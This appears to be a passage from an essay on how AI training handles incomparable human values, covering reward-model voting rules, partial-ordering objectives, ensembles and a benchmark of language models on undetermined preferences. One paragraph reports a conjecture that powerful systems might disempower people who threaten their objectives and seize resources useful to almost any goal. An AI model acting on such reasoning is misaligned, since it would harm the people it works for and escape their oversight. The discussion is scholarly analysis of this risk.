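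*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that developers can't avoid the Borda count by skipping the reward model, because direct preference optimization orders responses in the same way. But the original theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. It also assumes, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, that each response's score can vary freely. A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the best overall fit can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. This is worse than ranking responses that annotators left unranked, since it reverses a comparison on which they all agree.

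The voting rule also depends on how developers collect the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the method does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. Halpern and colleagues similarly explain that fitting scores to majority-vote labels ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, a different rule known as Copeland's. Whether developers keep every annotator's answer or only the majority's can therefore change which response comes first.

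### Whether the score is only a tool

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to treating human values as preferences that an AI system should satisfy. Reward functions treat these preferences as complete, which leaves out the possibility that values are incommensurable. People also often construct a preference from their reasons and values only when asked for one. The label then records how they resolved a conflict on that occasion, and they might resolve it differently in another context. The paper also criticizes developers for treating judgments about one norm, such as harmlessness, as preferences that take everything into account.

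It therefore recommends learning from rewards only for narrow tasks, in which people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale. A general assistant should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated. Agreed standards can still conflict, so hard cases would remain, but the negotiators would be responsible for deciding how to handle them, instead of leaving that to the fitting of a reward model.

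A developer can reply that a reward model is a training tool and not a theory of value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a proxy rather than a measuring device, and recommends judging it by how well it predicts new comparisons and how the trained system behaves. A single score also makes efficient use of labels. Twenty responses form 190 pairs. If annotators label each pair 20 times, a separate estimate for each pair uses only 20 labels, while each response's score uses 380 because it draws on comparisons with all 19 others. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses an example of this kind to argue that models which estimate each pair separately may be easier to exploit during training. But the example assumes that people's true preferences fit a single score. When they don't, pooling the comparisons can turn an even split between two responses into a prediction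 that one is preferred 64 per cent of the time.

The reply is right that using a reward model doesn't commit anyone to the view that values are completely ordered. The student can fix a weight to choose a career without believing it is the only correct weight. But she knows which weight she has fixed. The developers in the worked example never decided to put B between A and A+, yet training will still make B far more common than A.

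Developers' tests of a reward model may not reveal this. If annotators split evenly over A and B, a model that scores either one higher will agree with half of the new labels, so its accuracy on that pair gives no reason to change the scores. Checking its probabilities would be more useful, because the model predicts that 64 per cent of annotators will prefer B when only half do. Developers can do this only if they have kept the pairs that divided the annotators, with each annotator's answer.

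## Training objectives that leave some comparisons open

A single score ranks every pair of options, so it can't represent the pairs that divided annotators as unranked, even if developers have kept those pairs. The alternative is an objective that leaves some pairs unranked. Proposals of this kind differ in what the system learns, what training then optimises, and where a person or mechanism finally chooses between unranked options.

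### Why one gap is not enough

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objectives that rank every outcome. One of his examples is software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests. He relied on theorems in population ethics, including one by Arrhenius, which show that no complete ordering can satisfy certain sets of principles that are each hard to reject.

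- In World 1, everyone has an excellent life.
- World 2 contains the same people with even better lives, and a vast number of others whose lives are barely worth living. It should be at least as good as World 1, because the original people have gained and the added lives are worth living.
- World 3 has as many people as World 2, all equally well off, at a level slightly above that of the added people. If there are enough of them, World 3 should be at least as good as World 2.
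- In World 4, everyone is slightly better off than in World 3, so it is better than World 3.

Lives in World 4 are still barely worth living, so World 1 should be at least as good as World 4, but that would make World 4 better than itself. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem, because supervisors who make these comparisons one pair at a time will produce the same cycle.

Eckersley's solution is to leave some of the comparisons open. He proves that leaving only one open is never enough.

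1. Suppose that we leave open only how World 1 compares with World 4, and keep the other three comparisons.
2. World 4 is then better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 2, which is at least as good as World 1.
3. By transitivity, World 4 is better than World 1.
4. So the comparison between Worlds 1 and 4 is not open after all, and the principle that favoured World 1 is simply false.

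The same happens whichever single comparison we leave open, because the others always form a chain between its two ends. So at least two comparisons must stay open. Two of the four are enough in this cycle, since we can leave World 1 unranked against the other three worlds and keep the rest of the chain. Eckersley mentions Broome's vague neutral level as a theory of the right kind. If the neutral level may be as low as zero, Broome's theory leaves exactly these two comparisons open.

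Under the theorem, we need to leave only two comparisons open, but we still have to choose which two, and each choice weakens different principles. The theorem also doesn't show that we should avoid a complete ordering, since we could instead reject one of the principles, as philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion do. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a system while people disagree about it so deeply.

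He also offers a probabilistic version, in which the system might be 70 per cent sure that one world is better than another. Every complete ordering violates at least one of the *n* principles in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/*n* or more. With four principles, the system must give at least one of them at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated.

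This version suits people who think that hard cases are cases of ignorance, and Eckersley allows that the correct ordering may be unknowable. Someone who thinks that no ordering is correct has to explain what the probabilities measure. But the probabilities make it easier to act. A system could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds that of the second by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. With a partial ordering, the system might do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but Eckersley thinks none of these is ideal.

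He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower people unless those people probably threaten a wide range of the systems' objectives. This exception may be too broad for the conjecture to be very reassuring. Money and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so every ordering a system considers might favour taking them from human competitors.

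### Four answers instead of two

Drago and colleagues propose a method for fitting a partial ordering to people's answers, which Eckersley didn't provide. Annotators compare two options and can answer that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The model then gives each option a separate score for each objective. Developers must choose the number of objectives in advance.

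With two objectives, let *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ be the amounts by which the first option is ahead on each. A negative number means that it is behind. Each answer has a strength:

- first better: (*δ*₁ + *δ*₂)/2
- second better: −(*δ*₁ + *δ*₂)/2
- equally good: *α*
- incomparable: *γ*|*δ*₁ − *δ*₂|/√2 + *β*

The probability of an answer is *e* raised to its strength, divided by the sum of the same expression over all four answers. The numbers *α* and *β* represent how readily the annotator gives the last two answers, and *γ* represents how strongly conflict between the objectives leads to the answer "incomparable". With more objectives, the first two strengths use the sum of the differences, and the last uses their standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of objectives. With a single objective and only the first two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

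This model can represent the pattern that a single score could not, in which annotators prefer A+ to A but can't rank either against B. Suppose A scores (8, 2), B scores (2, 8) and A+ scores (11, 5), with *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0 and *γ* = 0.6.

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 88% | under 1% | 7% | 4% |
| A against B | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 98% |
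| A+ against B | 11% | under 1% | 1% | 88% |

Setting *γ* amounts to setting a range of weights. If *β* is 0 and there are two objectives, "first better" is more likely than "incomparable" exactly when the first option has the higher weighted total at every weight from 1/2 − *γ*/√2 to 1/2 + *γ*/√2. The first option's lead is smallest at one end of this range, where it equals the strength of "first better" minus the strength of "incomparable". In the example, the range runs from about 0.08 to 0.92, so a gain on one objective outweighs a loss on the other only if the gain is at least about 12 times as large. The narrower range from 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to a *γ* of about 0.14.

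The method becomes less reasonable as the number of objectives grows. A standard deviation measures how unequal the differences are, and differences can be very unequal even when they all favour the same option. The model may then treat an option as incomparable with another that it beats on every objective. Drago and colleagues show that with four or more objectives, no value of *γ* both avoids this problem and makes "incomparable" the most likely answer in every case of extreme conflict.

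### Why the fitting problem has more than one valley

The best-fitting parameters are easiest to find when the problem is convex, which means roughly that the landscape has one valley, so a method that keeps going downhill finds the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model of the four answers is convex in the score differences.

A reasonable model has to meet three conditions. If one option is far ahead on every objective, the most likely answer must be that it is better. If the options have the same scores, the most likely answer must be "equally good". If each option is far ahead on some objective, it must be "incomparable".

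We can see why these conditions exclude convexity by considering pairs in which the first option is ahead by *x* on one objective and behind by *x* on the other. We assume that swapping the two options only swaps the answers "first better" and "second better".

1. If the problem were convex, the logarithm of each answer's probability would be a curve in *x* that never bends upwards. A curve of this kind can level off at both ends only if it is flat everywhere.
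2. At both extremes "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability there is at least a quarter. Its curve levels off at both ends and is therefore flat, so its probability is some constant *p*.
3. At *x* = 0 the probability of "equally good" is above *p*, and at the extremes it is below *p*. Its curve isn't flat, so the probability must fall to zero at one extreme. Exchanging the options turns one extreme into the other, so it falls to zero at both.
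4. The curve for "first better" isn't flat either. If it were, the curve for "second better" would be flat too, and so would the one for "equally good". So the probability of "first better" falls to zero at one extreme, where "second better" has all the remaining probability, 1 − *p*. This must be less than *p*, so *p* is more than a half.
5. At *x* = 0, "equally good" and "incomparable" would then each have a probability above a half, which is impossible.

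In practice, the search may stop at a fit that isn't the best one. For their own model, Drago and colleagues can guarantee only that the error stays below a limit. Part of this limit shrinks as developers collect more answers, but another part depends on how often annotators answer "incomparable" and doesn't shrink. A slower method finds the best fit for two objectives, but it isn't known whether an efficient one exists for three.

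### What the answers leave undetermined

Even with a perfect fit, the answers determine each option's total across the objectives but determine the conflict between the objectives only up to scale. For example, scores of (8, 2) for A and (2, 8) for B with a *γ* of 0.6 fit the answers just as well as scores of (11, −1) for A and (−1, 11) for B with a *γ* of 0.3. With two objectives, it's also impossible to tell from the answers which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well, so an individual objective such as safety can't be recovered at all.

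This matters because the next stage of training uses the scores without *γ*. If one option is ahead of another by 7 and 1 on the first set of scores, it is ahead by 10 and behind by 2 on the second. The other option is therefore excluded under the first set but remains a possible choice under the second.

That stage is ordinary multi-objective reinforcement learning, which produces a collection of policies, or ways of behaving, each best under some weighting of the learned scores. With two objectives, Drago and colleagues prove that every policy in the collection is also best under some weighting of the true scores, although the collection may leave out other such policies. With three objectives, the guarantee is only approximate for some weightings, and with more than three it is too weak to be useful.

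Somebody then has to choose one policy from the collection. The technically safest choice is the one with the highest total, because the answers always determine it. Among annotators who say that one option is better, the model's predictions are exactly those of a Bradley-Terry model with these totals as scores. But totals rank every pair of options, so a developer who uses them returns to a complete ordering after collecting answers designed to avoid one.

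Drago and colleagues illustrate their model in a simulated grid world, without answers from real annotators, so we don't know whether people would use the fourth answer, "incomparable", as the model assumes. They could choose it because two values conflict, because the question is ambiguous, or because they lack information, and the model covers only the first case. Instead of relying on the word, developers can ask whether a slightly improved A is better than B, which annotators can answer without knowing any philosophy.

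### Frontiers and ensembles

A Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective. Wang's central claim in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2026) is that neither a frontier nor a weighted sum can distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. This is because a weighted sum ranks every pair of options, while a frontier may contain both incomparable and equal pairs.

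One of Wang's examples compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither contains more of both fruits, so both are on the frontier. If an apple is worth exactly 1.5 oranges to the consumer, each bundle is worth 8.5 oranges and they are equally good. If any rate from 1.4 to 1.6 is acceptable, the first bundle is worth less at the lowest rate and more at the highest, so they are unranked. The frontier is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the rate. A frontier can also include options that are very easy to compare, such as preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, if one of the objectives is to eat cake.

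Wang is right about frontiers, but he goes too far in concluding that a system designed to optimise can't identify hard choices. The model with four answers distinguishes "equally good" from "incomparable", and loses that distinction only when training reduces what it has learned to a frontier.

A frontier can still be useful to an authority. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States that simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded outcomes such as total deaths and differences in access between regions. The researchers could then eliminate any policy that did worse than another policy on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to the people responsible for it. Once chosen, a policy ranks all patients automatically.

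Wang suggests identifying hard choices with an ensemble of reward models that put slightly different weights on the same objectives. If every model ranks the same option highest, the system does too, and otherwise it treats the choice as hard. This is the unanimity rule applied to reward models. Wang takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible preference rankings to the members of a jury. He hasn't tested it, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. Someone must also decide which weights to include.

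Wang sets aside whether hard cases are vague, but his ensemble represents vagueness at least as well as it represents incomparability. Each reward model ranks every pair, so Broome could accept each one as a way of making "better" precise. Raz would have to say that every model is wrong about every incomparable pair, even though the rankings they all agree on are right.

The two views also lead to different choices from the same ensemble of reward models. If the weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, every model ranks A (8, 2) or B (2, 8) above option D, which scores 4.9 on both values. As before, this is a reason to exclude D if the comparison is vague, but not if the three options are incomparable. Wang's rule only detects disagreement among the models, so another rule is needed to decide whether to exclude D.

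The ensemble represents vague boundaries less well, whichever view is right. With the same weights, the system stops treating the choice between A and B as hard as soon as both of A's scores rise by more than 1.2. To make this boundary vague, we would need several ensembles, because it would have to be unclear which reward models belong in the right one. Rabinowicz's model of parity with vague edges likewise has several admissible sets of permissible rankings.

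### Systems that recognise hard choices

Ruth Chang has applied her theory of hard choices to AI. In a passage Wang quotes, she writes that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices". She thinks some systems already allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but that hard choices, as she understands them, are different and need a new approach. She recommends that a system pass such choices to a person. The philosopher Bryce Goodman has argued that hard choices in human life put a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions.

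Wang objects that neither of them specifies which technologies they mean or explains why AI must recognise hard choices when we never required older software to do so. Chang's view also raises a problem about evidence. It holds that a system should recognise when two options are on a par, but the small-improvement test gives the same result for parity, incomparability and vagueness. A developer could train a system to notice that small improvements don't settle a comparison, but it is hard to see what further answers from annotators would train it to recognise parity in particular.

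Chang's theory matters more in practice once a system has recognised a hard choice. She thinks people can give themselves a reason to choose an option by committing to it. Wang similarly distinguishes just picking an option from resolving a hard choice, which requires someone with no preference to form one by deliberating. He knows of no technology that lets a system change its objectives as people do, and he doubts that we should want one, since the new objectives might conflict with ours. If Chang is right that commitment makes a life one's own, there is also reason for a system not to make commitments about a person's career on their behalf.

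### Whether commensuration is only postponed

The main objection to all these proposals comes from Spizzirri (2026), who argues in *The Specification Trap* that they "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". A system can keep a frontier of unranked options indefinitely, but when it acts it has to take one of them. Spizzirri sees three ways to choose. An implicit weighting puts the values on a common scale after all. Arbitrary choice gives up the claim that the system is following human values. Asking a person every time is impractical, and the person's answers still don't show what ought to be done.

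Großmann (2026) makes a similar point about politics in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Some writers want to align AI with principles produced by a fair process instead of with one set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one value system is correct, but thinks we then have to decide which process is fair.

Both are right that someone or something must make the choice, but choosing doesn't always put the values on a common scale. The student doesn't do this with security and intellectual interest when she picks medicine from two careers she hasn't ranked. The objection is stronger for long plans, since an agent that plans many choices together comes close to acting on one complete ordering. A system that makes millions of related decisions may therefore need a fixed weight in practice.

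Postponing the choice can still matter, because the system keeps its definite comparisons, such as A+ over A, and the people who make the final choice can know that they are making one. With a single reward model, the fitted scores determine the choice, and developers may never learn that this has happened.

Whether it is practical to ask a person depends on how many pairs remain unranked. Suppose two options differ on two values, and the differences are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same spread. If the system knows nothing about the weights, half of such pairs are unranked. If it knows that each weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, only about one in eight is. A hospital might be able to refer one difficult case in eight to a committee. As Wang points out, a self-driving car can't refer any to its passengers if it has to decide in a second. And if developers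 use the committee's decisions to train a single score, that score will rank the pairs that had been left unranked.

Random choice is less arbitrary than Spizzirri suggests if the system first excludes every option that is definitely worse than another, because it then never contradicts a definite comparison. Like the student, a system could draw one admissible weight at random and use it for a whole task, but someone must set each weight's probability. Wang adds that randomising weakens the connection between a system's internal state and its choice, which makes it harder to hold the system accountable. The developers who chose to randomise would still be accountable for that decision.

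A third approach is to write principles in ordinary language and let a system apply them by judgment. In Constitutional AI, developers use written principles to generate feedback for training. Spizzirri objects that an instruction to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict between the two, so the system still has to decide in each case which should take priority. Wang makes the related criticism that training settles these trade-offs in advance by optimising a single reward.

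Wang's criticism is sound whenever developers turn judgments about principles into one score. But written principles, unlike a list of weights, can specify how to respond when values conflict. Suppose someone asks whether to give up a secure job to study philosophy. A principle could require the system to explain what each choice offers and leave the decision to that person. That response can be definitely better than a one-sided recommendation, even if neither career is better than the other. A reward model can then rank all the responses without implying a ranking of the careers.

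Spizzirri also doesn't reject specifications in general. He thinks a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to the system it governs. A health authority that revises its published weight with each budget avoids that mistake, even though it uses a complete ordering between revisions.

### Whether language models admit that a comparison is undetermined

A system that leaves hard comparisons to its users must first detect when its information doesn't settle one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested this with four models released in 2025. Each model received rankings of up to 200 items from one or more people and was asked questions that the rankings either settled or left open. Each model answered 30 questions of each type. For open questions, the only response marked correct was that the answer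 couldn't be determined.

The table gives the percentages of correct answers when the models had to say which of two items a person preferred. In the undetermined questions, neither item appeared in the person's ranking, and the prompt ended with "if known".

| Model | Determined, 200 items | Undetermined, 50 items | Undetermined, 100 items | Undetermined, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
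| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 70% | 90% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 63% | 50% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 100% | 57% | 22% |

With 50 or 100 items, all four models answered every determined question of this type correctly. They did much worse when asked to rank four items of which the person had ranked only two. The correct response was to return just those two. Gemini did so at most a fifth of the time, and the other three models never did.

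These questions are about missing information, whereas in a hard case we may know everything relevant. Another of the tests is closer to a hard case. Suppose someone ranks four items, from best to worst, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and we ask whether she prefers *a* and *d* together or *b* and *c* together. We know her whole ranking of the items, but it doesn't settle which bundle she prefers, because however we pair the items in one bundle with those in the other, each bundle has the better item in one pair.

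All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained twenty. In effect, they assumed a complete ordering in which the best item outweighs any number of lower-ranked items. They usually didn't mention that this was an assumption. In a repeated test of 60 such comparisons, Claude and GPT-OSS never said that the answer was undetermined. When the models could write programs to help them, they built the assumption into the programs and got all the undetermined bundle questions wrong.

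Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer generally helped, but it could also lead models to leave settled comparisons open. When the models had to work out a preference from a set of pairwise comparisons, this option helped Gemini recognise undetermined pairs, but Claude also chose it for pairs that the comparisons settled. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS made the same mistake even when the prompt didn't offer this answer, because they stopped searching before they found the chain of comparisons connecting the two items. Developers who want a system to leave hard comparisons open therefore also have to test it on easy ones.

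Hosseini and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of moral decisions, including who should receive a kidney, which found that language models don't reproduce the indecision people express about hard choices. Wang warns that behaviour alone can't show why a model is undecided, since a model may also split its answers evenly when two options are equally good or when it is uncertain. The small-improvement test could at least help developers rule out equality.
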